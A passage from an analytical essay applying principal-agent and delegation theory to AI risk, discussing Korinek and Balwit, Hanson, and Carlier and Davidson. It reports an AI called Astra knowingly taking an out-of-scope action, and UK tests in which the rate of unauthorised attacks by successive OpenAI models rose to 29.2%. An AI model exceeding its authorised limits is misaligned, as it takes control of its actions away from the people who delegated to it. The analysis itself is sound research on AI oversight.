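Korinek and Balwit separate three steps at which delegation can go wrong. The principal has to work out what she wants, convey it to the agent, and have the agent turn it into the right actions. If an agent misunderstands "cheapest", the failure is in conveying the goal, and a clearer instruction may fix it. When Astra reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, it had apparently understood the instruction, so rewording the instruction would probably help less.

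### Does the theory say anything about AI risk?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that research on principals and agents does not support the fear that delegation becomes more dangerous as agents become more intelligent. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and concluded that it provides little evidence either way about AI catastrophes. Its models rarely include a principal who is much less capable than her agent. In these models, contracts are also usually enforceable, and agents usually work because someone pays them.

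Delegation theory doesn't use payments, so the point about pay is a weaker objection to it. The point about enforcement is a stronger one, because a delegation set is useful only if the agent stays inside it. The gap in ability is also a problem, because an owner can't list or rule out actions she has never thought of. Dworczak and Smolin's trust region and Fudenberg and Liang's limits on information, both described earlier, were designed for AI that might be working against its user, but they too depend on the limits holding.

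Korinek and Balwit give a reason to expect the economic models to apply at least partly to AI. Programmers often have to build on systems that they can change only in part, much as employers have to work around what their employees want.

Hanson's point holds in the baseline model. If an AI's bias stays the same and its errors shrink, the owner's loss can only fall. Greater capability hurts her only if it also increases the bias or gives the AI new ways around its limits. The UK tests are consistent with AIs gaining new ways around their limits, since the rate of unauthorised attacks rose from zero to 6.3% and then 29.2% over three successive OpenAI models. But completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to break the rules, so part of the rise may be because older models attempted attacks and failed. In the shopping study, the price difference for flights grew from $13 to $107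 between the smallest and largest versions of GPT-5, then fell to $92 in the newer GPT-5.5.
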